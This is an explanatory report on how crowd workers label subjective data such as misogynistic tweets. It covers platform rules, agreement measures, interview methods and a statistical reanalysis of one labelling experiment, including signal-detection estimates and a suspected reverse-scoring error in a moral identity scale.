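# Combining labelling experiments with interviews to study how crowd workers reason about labels

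## Crowd labelling, annotator bias and the reasons for adding interviews

Crowd labelling is the practice of paying many people small sums, through an online platform, to sort texts, images or other data into categories. In a typical task, a worker reads a tweet and decides whether it is hate speech. Researchers and companies use the labels to train software to sort new material the same way, and to test how well it does so. Crowd workers, the people who do the labelling, often disagree with one another, and some of the disagreement is correlated with their politics, background or attitudes. To study this, researchers often compare workers' questionnaire answers with their labels. In fewer studies, they also ask workers how they decide. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) did both in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, measuring how 109 workers labelled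 tweets for misogynistic hate speech and interviewing nine workers.

### From task to dataset

Those workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years a standard place to buy labels. The platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). While it ran, a requester, meaning a person or organisation with work to hand out, wrote and posted a small task, which the platform called a Human Intelligence Task (HIT). According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *HIT attributes*, the requester also chose, among other things, the reward, the time a worker had to finish, the number of workers who could answer the same task, and the qualifications a worker needed. The qualifications affected who did the labelling. Amazon kept statistics on each worker, and a requester could use them to admit only people with an approval rating of 95% or more, an example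 given in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Managing qualification types*.

A worker looked through the tasks open to them, accepted one, followed the requester's instructions and submitted an answer. The requester then had up to 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* stated that Amazon took no part in this decision. If the requester rejected the work, the worker was not paid and their approval rate fell, which could exclude them from later tasks. Returning a task unfinished did not lower the rate.

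Amazon's advice on when to reject work was not quite consistent. The *FAQs* warned workers that a requester might reject an answer simply because they believed it was wrong. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work*, written for requesters, recommended rejection only where a worker had clearly made no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise someone for misreading unclear instructions. Requesters could also leave the decision to software, which, under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Assignment Review Policies*, compared a worker's answers with a set of known answers and approved or rejected the work according to the score. This is ordinary quality control for questions such as whether a photograph contains a dog, but when the question is whether a tweet is hateful, the "known answer" is somebody's judgement, and a worker who wants to be paid has a reason to guess it.

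Prolific, which still operates and is used in many academic studies, has different rules for rejection. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows researchers to reject participants for reasons that include exceptionally fast completion (three standard deviations below the mean time), failed attention checks and lack of effort. It does not allow them to reject a participant for falling below an accuracy threshold they set. They may exclude that participant from the analysis but still have to pay. Rejection is serious on Prolific too, because the platform removes participants who receive too many rejections.

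The requester usually has several labels for each item and needs one, which is commonly chosen by majority vote. Some teams also have specialists label part of the data. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use the field's terms "silver labels" for the aggregated votes of ordinary annotators and "gold labels" for the trusted set, which often comes from experts. A developer then gives the texts and their final labels to a learning algorithm, which adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer tests the classifier on labelled texts that were kept out of the training.

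Majority voting discards disagreement, so if three of five workers call a tweet harmless, the classifier is trained only on that label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey newer methods that keep every worker's label and also try to predict the disagreement, which earlier work usually treated as noise. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argue that "ground truth", the usual name for labels that a project assumes to be correct, results from choices about whom to recruit, what to tell them and how to merge their answers.

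How much those choices matter depends on the task. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a range from objective tasks (is there a dog in this picture?) to subjective ones (what is your favourite colour?), with many partly subjective tasks in between. Labelling hate speech is partly subjective, because there is little to discuss about a rape threat but a great deal to discuss about a sarcastic compliment. Tasks can also be more subjective than they look. Harvey and colleagues mention judging the skin tone of a person in a photograph, which in practice depends on who is looking.

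### Bias compared with what?

Annotator bias is a systematic difference in labels associated with the annotator's identity or circumstances rather than with the item. This definition excludes random error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which scatters labels in no particular direction, from systematic error, which pushes them consistently away from the concept the researcher meant to measure. Random error is common. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some of the disagreement between two workers would also appear if one worker labelled the same items again a week later. Some variation falls between random error and lasting bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns the human ratings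 that developers use to train chatbots, distinguishes lasting differences between annotators from variation that arises during the work.

A systematic difference also has to be measured against a reference. Suppose one worker tags 12 of 20 tweets as hate speech and another tags 8. We cannot tell from these counts alone which worker is right. Researchers often use expert labels as the reference, and "accuracy" then means the share of a worker's labels that match the experts'. If the experts tagged 12 tweets, the second worker seems to miss hate speech, but if they tagged 8, the first seems to over-label it. Hettiachchi and colleagues measure accuracy this way and state that their expert labels are not equivalent to ground truth, because the definition of hate speech is disputed.

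Workers' labels can also be compared with those of other annotators instead of experts, usually by using the majority label. This puts anyone who belongs to a minority at a disadvantage. A worker who recognises an insult that most people have never heard will look unreliable, and workers with more of this knowledge will score worse.

A third option is to compare groups. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed who labelled tweets as sexist, using White annotators as the baseline. Black annotators had 5.5 times the baseline odds of choosing "sexist", and Latino annotators had a little under half. Differences between men and women were not significant. The choice of baseline affects which group seems to deviate, since with Black annotators as the baseline, the same result would read as a White tendency to overlook sexism. Features of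 the tweets affected the label more than the annotators' demographics.

Even the definition in the instructions works as a reference point. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 American participants on Prolific to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. Each participant got one definition of each kind, chosen at random from several in the research literature. Ratings for "linguistic bias" averaged 3.77 among participants whose definition was about word choice and 2.97 among those whose definition was about demeaning labels. By contrast, political orientation and attitudes to gender had effects of no more than 0.10 points. Politics may well matter more when workers label abusive tweets than when they rate news articles. But when a study finds that conservative workers are "inaccurate", it means that their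 labels differ from those one set of experts gave using one definition.

### Five sources of a doubtful label

Harvey and colleagues sort the reasons for a mismatch between a worker's label and the expert label into five categories: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. In an invented example, a stranger replies to a journalist's tweet about tax policy with "Cute. Now go and make dinner." The expert label is "hate speech", but the worker chooses "not hate speech".

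| Source | How the worker could have arrived at the label | What Harvey and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The instructions ask for a full reading; the worker is tired and only scans for slurs | Retrain the worker, give feedback, or filter workers |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not say whether a condescending joke counts | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The reply appears on its own, so the worker cannot tell that it comes from a stranger or that its target is a woman | Re-process the data, or remove the item |
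| Subjectivity | The worker reads with care and finds the reply rude but not hateful | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Identity | The requester wanted the judgement of women who receive such replies, and the worker is not one of them | Filter workers |

The label in the dataset is the same in all five rows, but the remedies differ, and the wrong one does harm. For example, a requester who wrote vague instructions may assume the worker made an error, reject the work, and so punish a careful worker. The remedy for subjectivity is debatable.

 

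Stricter instructions bring workers' labels closer to the requester's view of what counts as hateful. This is an improvement only if the requester wanted that view rather than the workers' own.

Annotator bias does not correspond to any single row. "Identity" in this scheme means that the wrong sort of person did the job, whatever they answered. A difference between men's and women's labels could come from subjectivity, but it could also come from ambiguity, if the instructions leave a gap that the two groups tend to fill differently.

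Harvey and colleagues based the scheme on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality, dated from 1972 to 2026, and on hour-long interviews in late 2025 with ten people who had worked on annotation projects. All ten had labelled data and nine had also managed annotators, but all held research roles and were based in North America. Nine of the ten raised subjectivity, while only two raised impossibility and two raised identity. The five sources are therefore a sensible list of what can go wrong, drawn up largely from a manager's perspective, but they provide no estimate of how often each occurs among crowd workers.

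### Measuring agreement

Most projects watch for such trouble with a single number, the agreement among annotators. The simplest version is the percentage of items on which two people chose the same label. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject it, chiefly because it has no meaningful zero: two people who never read the items would still agree on some of them. They recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

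alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. Systematic disagreement can push the value below zero.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with two observers, Meg and Owen, who each judge ten items as 0 or 1. Read 1 as "hate speech" and 0 as "not hate speech", and the ten items sort into four groups:

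| | Owen chose "hate speech" | Owen chose "not hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Meg chose "hate speech" | one item (item 2) | one item (item 9) |
| Meg chose "not hate speech" | three items (items 1, 3 and 6) | five items (all the rest) |

Meg and Owen differ on items 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.4. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all 20 (14 zeros and 6 ones) differ, which is (14/20 × 6/19) + (6/20 × 14/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, which is barely better than chance. Five of their six agreements are on zeros, the more common label, and they agree on only one case of hate speech.

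For ratings on a scale, alpha treats ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. Researchers have no agreed threshold for a good value. Hayes and Krippendorff use 0.80 as one example of a minimum, but values for subjective tasks are often far lower. In the media bias experiment, Wessel and colleagues found an alpha of 0.56 for political bias and 0.11 for gender bias among people who had rated the same article under the same definition.

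Meg and Owen could have reached an alpha of 1 by misreading the instructions in the same way, so a high alpha would not have shown that their ratings were right. A low alpha also doesn't show which of the five sources of disagreement is responsible. Harvey and colleagues recommend asking the same person to label the same item again later, since a worker who gives the same unpopular answer twice is probably not just careless. They cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such a measure, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research.

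### What a correlation leaves out

Questionnaires add information about the annotator. Researchers can measure sexist attitudes or political leaning, for example, and check whether the scores correlate with the labels. One study that Hettiachchi and colleagues discuss found that annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Even a reliable result like this may not explain how the belief leads to the label.

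The same correlation could arise in several ways. A worker with sexist attitudes may see the contempt in "Now go and make dinner" but think it too mild to count. This worker has a high labelling threshold, meaning that they need a lot of evidence before they choose "hate speech". Another may take the line for friendly teasing and see no contempt at all. A third may disagree with the instructions, try to follow them anyway and misjudge what the requester wants. Attitudes may also play no direct part, and workers with high questionnaire scores may happen to work faster. Each possibility calls for a different response from the requester, but questionnaire scores and labels alone can't show which is correct. Hettiachchi and colleagues say they added interviews because the quantitative comparison offers little insight into how workers make sense of a task or whether they try to put their own beliefs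 aside.

The form of the task makes the problem worse. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 101 papers on subjective annotation with the methods of qualitative research, in which researchers read the material themselves and revise their categories as they go. Crowd workers get a fixed list of labels and can usually do no more with a difficult case than mark it "unsure". Wan and colleagues propose, among other changes, that annotators explain their labels. A written explanation, often called a rationale, is easy to collect, but it doesn't let researchers ask the annotator follow-up questions.

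An interviewer can investigate why workers chose a label by asking what they took the reply to the journalist to mean. One worker might say that they had no idea who was speaking to whom, which points to impossibility. Another might say that they had noticed the insult but thought hate speech required a threat, which points to ambiguity in the instructions. Interviews can also bring up influences that no one thought to put in the questionnaire, such as fear of rejection. However, workers' accounts of their decisions may be incomplete or mistaken.

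### Interview methods

Most of the studies that add interviews use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but may reorder them and follow up freely. Harvey and colleagues began with broad requests, such as asking interviewees to describe their annotation process, and then asked about particular tools or decisions as they came up. The prepared questions make the interviews comparable, and the follow-up questions let the interviewer explore unexpected answers.

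A worker interviewed about last month's labels has to reconstruct them from memory. In a think-aloud session, workers say what they are thinking as they do the task. This removes most of the delay, but talking may change how carefully they read. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed workers as they annotated, so that the conversation could focus on the tweet in front of them.

After the interviews are transcribed, researchers often use thematic analysis to reduce them to a few findings. The analyst attaches short codes to passages ("guesses what the requester wants", "looks for slurs") and groups the codes into themes that recur across interviews. In the study by Harvey and colleagues, the first author started with codes based on the research questions, added new ones while reading, and then recoded every transcript with the full set. In *From Queries to Criteria* (2025), a study of how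 astronomers evaluate language models, four authors each coded one or two interviews on their own, merged their themes, coded three more interviews together and then revised the scheme over several rounds. Having more coders makes it easier to catch an interpretation that only one person would make. With any number of coders, though, themes are also labels that people put on text, and analysts can disagree about them just as crowd workers do.

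### Three designs

A mixed-methods study collects both numerical and qualitative data and uses them together. Social scientists usually give three reasons for doing this: to check one kind of evidence against another (triangulation), to explain a numerical result they already have, or to develop an instrument, such as a questionnaire or a set of instructions, for a later measurement. The reason affects whom to interview and when.

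Hettiachchi and colleagues used a separate-sample design, interviewing different workers from those whose labels they measured. This design is useful for checking general findings. If workers' attitudes appear to affect their labels in the measured data, and other workers describe struggling to keep their opinions out of the task, the two findings support each other. The design is also practical because the researchers need not trace anyone from the first study. However, interviewees cannot explain any particular label in the measured data, because someone else chose it.

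A same-person design closes this gap by interviewing some of the labellers themselves. It suits studies that need to explain a result, because the interviewer can pick out the workers whose labels were furthest from the experts', show them those items and ask what happened. However, it depends on people coming back. The astronomy study followed this pattern with users of a language model, and 11 of the 19 participants it invited agreed to an interview. Those who accept may well be the more conscientious or the more talkative. A variant does without a separate interview. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) calculated agreement among its annotators, who then discussed the disputed sentences while the researchers sat in and took notes on why each had chosen a label.

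In an interviews-first design, researchers use interviews to help develop a later labelling task. If interviewees say they judge a tweet by whether its target would feel threatened, the researchers can ask several hundred workers about threat. They can then measure how common this consideration is and whether it correlates with the labels. These measurements do not show that the interviewees described their own thinking correctly, and the task will omit any consideration that nobody mentioned in the interviews.

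## A labelling experiment with 109 Mechanical Turk workers

All the measurements in the project by Hettiachchi and colleagues come from its labelling experiment, which they call Study 1. They conclude from it that workers' politics, personality, moral outlook and sexist attitudes significantly affected how accurately they labelled misogynistic tweets. Accuracy means agreement with the expert labels, so a worker can score low by failing to tell hateful tweets from harmless ones or by choosing "hate speech" more readily than the experts did. The published counts are detailed enough to separate these two causes, at least roughly.

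### The tweets and the expert labels

The researchers wanted varied hate speech, so they started from its targets rather than searching for tweets by keyword. One of them, an expert in anti-discrimination, free speech and media law, listed 16 public figures likely to attract misogynistic abuse, and seven agreed to take part. The seven were authors, journalists and activists in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with an average of about 194,000 followers. The team collected 5,000 recent tweets for each person, dropped any that mentioned more than one account (so that the target would be clear) and kept 2,000 per person, or 14,000 in all.

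Two other authors, a woman and a man, independently labelled all 14,000 tweets. The expert then reviewed their labels, discussed the conflicts with them and decided the final labels. The paper doesn't report how often the first two agreed. The experiment used all 50 tweets whose final label was hateful, plus 90 non-hateful tweets chosen at random. Hateful tweets therefore made up 36% of the experimental set, compared with about 0.36% of the original 14,000.

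The experts sorted the hateful tweets into five kinds:

| Kind of hate speech | Meaning | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and violent abuse | Death and rape threats, or claims that a woman deserves violence | 4 |
| Sexualised abuse | Reduces women to objects for men's sexual use | 9 |
| Other objectifying speech | Treats women as valuable only if attractive or useful to others | 7 |
| Other contemptuous speech | Expresses hatred or disrespect, typically treating women as inferior | 10 |
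| Other hate speech | Anything else the annotator thinks ought to count | 20 |

The largest group is the one whose definition leaves the decision to the annotator, so even a worker who followed the instructions perfectly would have had to guess what the experts thought should count.

### Two phases of labelling, then the questionnaires

Workers could join if they had completed more than 1,000 tasks, had an approval rate above 95%, were in the United States and held Mechanical Turk's qualification for adult content. All workers completed two phases in the same order. In phase 1, each worker labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". In phase 2, they labelled 15 different tweets as one of the five kinds of hate speech or as "not hate speech". Before each phase, workers read instructions that described each available label and gave two example tweets for it. They could reopen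 these instructions at any time.

The workers then completed three questionnaires in random order. A 44-item questionnaire measured the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The 20-item Moral Identity Questionnaire measured "moral self", or how closely people identify with moral values, and "moral integrity", or how much they value acting on their principles. The 22-item Ambivalent Sexism Inventory measured hostile sexism, or open antagonism towards women, and benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection.

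Questions about gender, politics and income came last. Earlier research had found that asking people about their demographics first can make them more self-aware and change their later answers, an effect known as priming. For example, a worker who has just ticked "conservative" might label the next tweet as they think a conservative should. This order kept the demographic questions from affecting the labels, but the labelling could still have affected the questionnaire answers, because workers answered the items on sexism soon after reading up to 30 tweets, many of them abusive.

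The researchers placed two attention checks among the tweets and excluded nine workers who failed at least one. The remaining 109 workers gave 30 responses each, or 3,270 in total. The published label counts add up to 1,526 per phase, or 14 per worker, probably because each phase included one attention check that the counts leave out. Workers spent about 15 seconds on each tweet and an average of 18.4 minutes on the whole task, with a standard deviation of 10.4 minutes.

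### The published results

Workers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.149 in phase 1. In phase 2 it was 0.161 when the five kinds of hate speech were treated as one label and 0.086 when they were treated separately. Workers found it especially hard to identify the kind of hate speech. Of the 38 labels they gave in phase 2 to tweets that the experts had classed as threats and violent abuse, only nine matched the experts' category, and eight were "not hate speech".

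Accuracy differed greatly by political leaning. In phase 1, the 39 left-leaning workers matched the expert label 70.3% of the time on average, the 23 centrists 57.5% and the 47 right-leaning workers 62.6%. In phase 2, the figures were 68.7%, 52.5% and 53.6%. The left-leaning group was significantly more accurate than each of the others in both phases, while centrists and right-leaning workers did not differ significantly. The reported p-value for the gap between left and right in phase 1, below 0.001, looks too small, since an ordinary t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives about 0.01. The gap in phase 2 is twice as wide, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger.

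Left-leaning workers also chose a hate speech label less often than right-leaning workers (28.9% of the time against 41.5% in phase 1, and 45.4% against 68.1% in phase 2). Men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy in either phase. Women chose a hate speech label more often than men in phase 1 (42.4% against 31.4%), but the difference in phase 2 was not significant.

For the questionnaires, Hettiachchi and colleagues calculated Spearman rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how far workers who rank high on one thing also rank high on another. The values for both phases together were:

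| Questionnaire score | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with share of tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity | −0.607 | 0.567 |
| Moral self | 0.384 | −0.312 |
| Agreeableness | 0.459 | −0.435 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.350 | −0.428 |
| Openness | 0.298 | −0.286 |
| Extraversion | −0.271 | 0.226 |
| Neuroticism | −0.129 | 0.250 |
| Benevolent sexism | −0.467 | 0.477 |
| Hostile sexism | −0.173 | 0.132 |

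The paper's summary refers to "sexist attitudes" in general, but the result depends mainly on benevolent sexism. With 109 workers, a correlation must be at least about 0.19 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and neither correlation for hostile sexism is that large. Most readers would probably expect openly hostile views of women to distort labels of misogyny, so these weak correlations deserve as much attention as the positive findings.

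### Hits and false flags

Accuracy combines how often workers flagged hateful tweets with how often they left other tweets unflagged. The table below separates the two. Its rates were calculated for this report from the counts of each label that Hettiachchi and colleagues published, treating the five kinds of hate speech in phase 2 as one.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on hateful tweets that were "hate speech" (hits) | 279 of 556 (50%) | 401 of 535 (75%) |
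| Labels on non-hateful tweets that were "hate speech" (false flags) | 268 of 970 (28%) | 495 of 991 (50%) |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy of always answering "not hate speech" | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.29 | −0.34 |

The accuracy figures agree with the averages published for the three political groups, weighted by group size. They are low. A worker who labelled every tweet "not hate speech" would have been about as accurate as the average worker in phase 1 and six percentage points more accurate in phase 2. That worker would have found no hate speech, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful someone's labels are on this set of tweets.

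The last two rows use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people perceive something from how willing they are to report it. Suppose each tweet gives a worker an impression of hatefulness that can be placed on a scale. Hateful tweets give stronger impressions on average than non-hateful ones, but the two groups overlap. The worker flags any tweet whose impression is above their labelling threshold. Discrimination, written d-prime, is the distance between the average impressions from hateful and non-hateful tweets, measured in standard deviations. The threshold measure, c, is zero when the worker's threshold lies halfway between those averages. A positive c means the worker is reluctant to flag tweets, and a negative c means they flag readily.

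Both measures come from the hit rate and the false-flag rate. A function called z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 28% becomes about −0.59:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-flag rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-flag rate)]

For phase 1, d-prime is 0.00 − (−0.59), or about 0.60 when calculated from unrounded values, and c is half of 0.59, or about 0.29. A d-prime of 0.60 is modest. Given one hateful and one non-hateful tweet, a worker with this d-prime would judge the hateful one more hateful about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In phase 2, the figure is 68%. These values pool workers with different thresholds, which tends to make discrimination look a little worse than it was for the typical worker.

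### Did clearer instructions help?

Workers in phase 2 mostly became more willing to say "hate speech", and there is little evidence that they became better at recognising it. They flagged 75% of the hateful tweets, up from 50% in phase 1, but they also flagged 50% of the tweets that were not hateful, up from 28%. Their threshold for flagging a tweet fell by 0.63, while discrimination improved by only about 0.08, which is less than its standard error (roughly 0.10, even if we treat every label as independent). Hettiachchi and colleagues treat the increase in hateful tweets flagged as support for the view that clear instructions and examples play a vital role in subjective tasks, but greater willingness to flag any tweet could explain most of that increase.

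A requester may still want that change. A social media company that sends flagged tweets to human reviewers might accept many false flags to catch another quarter of the abuse, but a company that deletes flagged tweets automatically would delete half of the harmless tweets.

The change is also hard to attribute to the instructions. Every worker did phase 1 first, so by phase 2 they had practice and had already read 14 tweets, about five of them hateful. They also labelled different tweets in phase 2. The instructions in phase 1 had descriptions and examples too, although for two labels instead of six. In phase 2, five of the six options meant "hate speech", so a worker who was unsure whether a sneer counted might have found it easy to choose "other contemptuous speech" when plain "hate speech" would have seemed too strong.

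Extra options also affect the results of workers who are not reading. If their clicks were spread evenly over the options, they would flag half of all tweets in phase 1 and five-sixths in phase 2. This could account for much of the rise in false flags, but not all of it. Random clicks could have made up at most about 55% of the answers in phase 1, because a larger share would have produced more false flags than the 28% observed. If the share was the same in phase 2, random clicking could have raised false flags by at most 18 percentage points, but they rose by 22. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some workers the long instructions with two options and others the short instructions with six.

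### Flagging more lowers accuracy by itself

Because 90 of the 140 tweets were non-hateful, workers who flagged more tweets tended to lose accuracy whatever their reasons. Take a worker who ignores the tweets and flags a share q of them at random. This worker is right about q of the hateful tweets and about 1 − q of the others:

accuracy = (50/140) × q + (90/140) × (1 − q) = 0.643 − 0.286q

Someone who flags 20% of tweets at random scores 58.6%, and someone who flags 60% at random scores 47.1%. The first looks more accurate by over 11 points, though neither can tell hateful tweets from harmless ones. The share of tweets flagged affects comparisons between the phases in the same way. Workers' accuracy fell by more than five points from phase 1 to phase 2, but if half the tweets had been hateful and workers had kept the same hit and false-flag rates, it would have risen slightly, from 61.3%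 to 62.5%.

This matters for interpreting the questionnaire results. Hettiachchi and colleagues observe that the correlations with flagging mostly run in the opposite direction to those with accuracy. In their full table, this is true for all nine scores, in each phase and overall. The two sets of correlations therefore partly reflect the same behaviour. If people who score high on benevolent sexism want to protect women and so flag anything rude about them, they will lose accuracy on this set of tweets even if they perceive misogyny as well as anyone else. The same habit could make them the most accurate workers on a set of mostly hateful tweets.

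### What remains of the differences by politics and gender

The published averages also allow an estimate of each group's hit and false-flag rates. In phase 1, 36.4% of the labels were for hateful tweets and 63.6% for the others. If every group saw this average mix, then with h for the hit rate and f for the false-flag rate:

share flagged = 0.364h + 0.636f

accuracy = 0.364h + 0.636(1 − f)

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that accuracy minus share flagged equals 0.636(1 − 2f). For left-leaning workers, this difference is 0.703 − 0.289 = 0.414, so f is about 17%. The first equation then gives an h of about 49%. The other rows in this table are also new calculations using the same method. The paper's text does not give the share that centrists flagged in phase 1, but the totals imply about 36%.

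| Group | Hit rate | False-flag rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, phase 1 | 49% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Centre, phase 1 | 41% | 33% | 0.2 |
| Right-leaning, phase 1 | 56% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Left-leaning, phase 2 | 70% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Centre, phase 2 | 71% | 57% | 0.4 |
| Right-leaning, phase 2 | 81% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Men, phase 1 | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |
| Women, phase 1 | 58% | 34% | 0.6 |

In phase 1, men and women seem to have differed only in their threshold for flagging a tweet. Women flagged many more tweets, both hateful and not, but the two groups told the two kinds of tweet apart equally well. Their accuracy did not differ significantly because women's extra correct flags nearly made up for their extra false ones.

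In phase 1, left-leaning and right-leaning workers found similar shares of the hateful tweets, but right-leaning workers flagged about twice as many of the tweets that the experts considered harmless. Left-leaning workers were more accurate, partly because they had a higher threshold for flagging. Under the formula for random flagging, their lower share of flags would account for 3.6 points of the 7.7-point accuracy gap in phase 1 and 6.5 points of the 15.1-point gap in phase 2. The rest of the gap arose because they were better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones, or at least agreed more closely with the experts about which tweets were hateful.

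Conservative workers flagged more tweets than liberals did and missed no more of the hateful ones, which is surprising because one might expect them to overlook misogyny. Centrists had the lowest discrimination in both phases, so it did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. There were only 23 centrists, so this may be chance, but it would also make sense if inattentive workers tended to choose the middle option when asked about their politics. The paper acknowledges that some workers may also have given false answers about themselves.

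### Careless answers

Careless answering could produce correlations between questionnaire scores and labels even if attitudes do not influence judgement. A worker who clicks without reading has low accuracy, about 50% with two options and 40% with six. Their questionnaire scores also tend towards the middle of each scale, whereas attentive people usually rate themselves above the middle on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. So if some of the 109 workers were careless, these three scores should correlate positively with accuracy, and more strongly in phase 2, where random clicking lowers accuracy more. The published correlations follow this pattern. For example, the correlation between conscientiousness and accuracy is 0.175 in phase 1 and 0.381 in phase 2.

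Some of the labels are also hard to explain as considered opinions. In phase 1, workers flagged tweets that the experts had called threats and violent abuse only 22 times out of 47, no more often than milder kinds of hate speech. That category has only four tweets, and missing context may have made them look harmless. But in phase 2, workers chose "threats and violent abuse" or "sexualised abuse" 113 times for tweets that the experts did not consider hateful. People can reasonably disagree about contempt, but it is harder to see a threat in a tweet where three other people found nothing hateful.

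Still, everyone in the analysis had passed both attention checks, and the average pace was not suspicious. At about 15 seconds per tweet, the labelling took seven and a half minutes, which left 11 minutes for the instructions, the demographics and 86 questionnaire items. The spread is more worrying, since a worker one standard deviation faster than average finished everything in eight minutes. Conscientious people may also read tweets with more care, in which case the correlation is genuine but has nothing to do with their views about women. The researchers could test whether carelessness affected the result by repeating the analysis without workers who gave the same answer to long runs of items or agreed with statements that contradict each other.

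A related habit is agreeing with everything, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It would raise scores on any scale where agreement counts as a high score, and a worker who tends to answer "yes" in a questionnaire might also tend to answer "yes" when asked whether something is hate speech. This could explain part of the result for benevolent sexism, but hostile sexism should then show a similar correlation, and its correlation is much weaker.

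### The puzzle of moral integrity

Moral integrity had the strongest and strangest correlation with accuracy, with higher-scoring workers agreeing less often with the experts (−0.607). Workers with higher scores for moral self agreed more often (0.384). Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest, partly on the basis of their interviews, that accurate labelling requires workers to suppress their own values. A simpler possibility is that the integrity scale is reversed, so that higher scores indicate lower integrity.

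The Moral Identity Questionnaire comes from Black and Reynolds (2016). Alabèrnia-Segura, Feixas and Gallardo-Pujol (2023), who validated a Spanish version in *Moral Identity Questionnaire (MIQ)*, explain that the first eight items measure moral self and the other twelve measure moral integrity. Tissot, Van Hiel and colleagues (2022) note in *The Moral Identity Questionnaire predicts prosocial behavior better* that all the moral self items are worded positively and all the integrity items negatively. Someone who agrees that it is important to treat people fairly gains a point for moral self. Someone who agrees that they would go along with a group decision they knew to be wrong shows a lack of integrity, so the researcher has to reverse that answer before adding it up. Without this step, a high "integrity" score would mean low integrity, and the correlation of −0.607 would mean that workers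 with more integrity were more accurate.

The paper does not state how these items were scored, but results from other samples give reason to suspect a reversal. Tissot and colleagues found that integrity and moral self scores rise together, with a correlation of 0.40 among 282 Belgian students and 0.66 among 245 British adults on Prolific. Two closely correlated scores cannot have strongly opposite correlations with a third measure. If the two scores had correlated at 0.66 among the Mechanical Turk workers, and integrity correlated at −0.607 with accuracy, moral self could have correlated with accuracy at no more than about 0.20, but the published value is 0.384. For both published values to be right, the two scores could have correlated at no more than about 0.50. That is possible, since the correlation among the Belgian students was below this level, but the Mechanical Turk workers would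 then have differed from the Prolific sample, which resembles them most.

Research on other traits suggests the same. In *Russian-Language Version of the Moral Identity Questionnaire*, Sychev and Protasova (2023) found that, among 322 students, moral identity scores rose with agreeableness and fell with a tendency towards academic dishonesty. Alabèrnia-Segura and colleagues found negative correlations between moral identity and traits such as psychopathy. In Study 1, by contrast, agreeableness and integrity have opposite relations to accuracy. Reversing the sign for integrity would bring it into line with moral self, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

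Careless answering could also explain the published negative correlation between integrity and accuracy if the negative items were not reverse-scored. The Prolific sample had a mean integrity score of 4.17 out of 5 after proper scoring, so the typical careful person disagrees with the negative items and has a raw average of about 1.8. A careless worker who answers near the middle of the scale would have a raw average of about 3. Without reverse-scoring, that worker would seem to have unusually high integrity along with low accuracy. With proper scoring, carelessness predicts a positive correlation, so it cannot explain the published one.

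This evidence doesn't prove a scoring error, but anyone with the raw questionnaire data could quickly confirm or rule one out by checking whether the two moral scores correlate positively. Until someone does, the result is weak support for any theory about workers suppressing their values.

### Could the correlations be chance?

The full table has 54 correlations, because it pairs each of nine scores with each of two outcomes for phase 1, phase 2 and both phases together. If no real relationships existed, we would expect two or three of the 54 to be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni method, a strict correction that divides the 5% by 54, requires a correlation of about 0.31, and 26 of the 54 exceed it. They include all six for moral integrity and all six for benevolent sexism. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the correlations with these two scores, but a reasonable one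 for those with hostile sexism and neuroticism.

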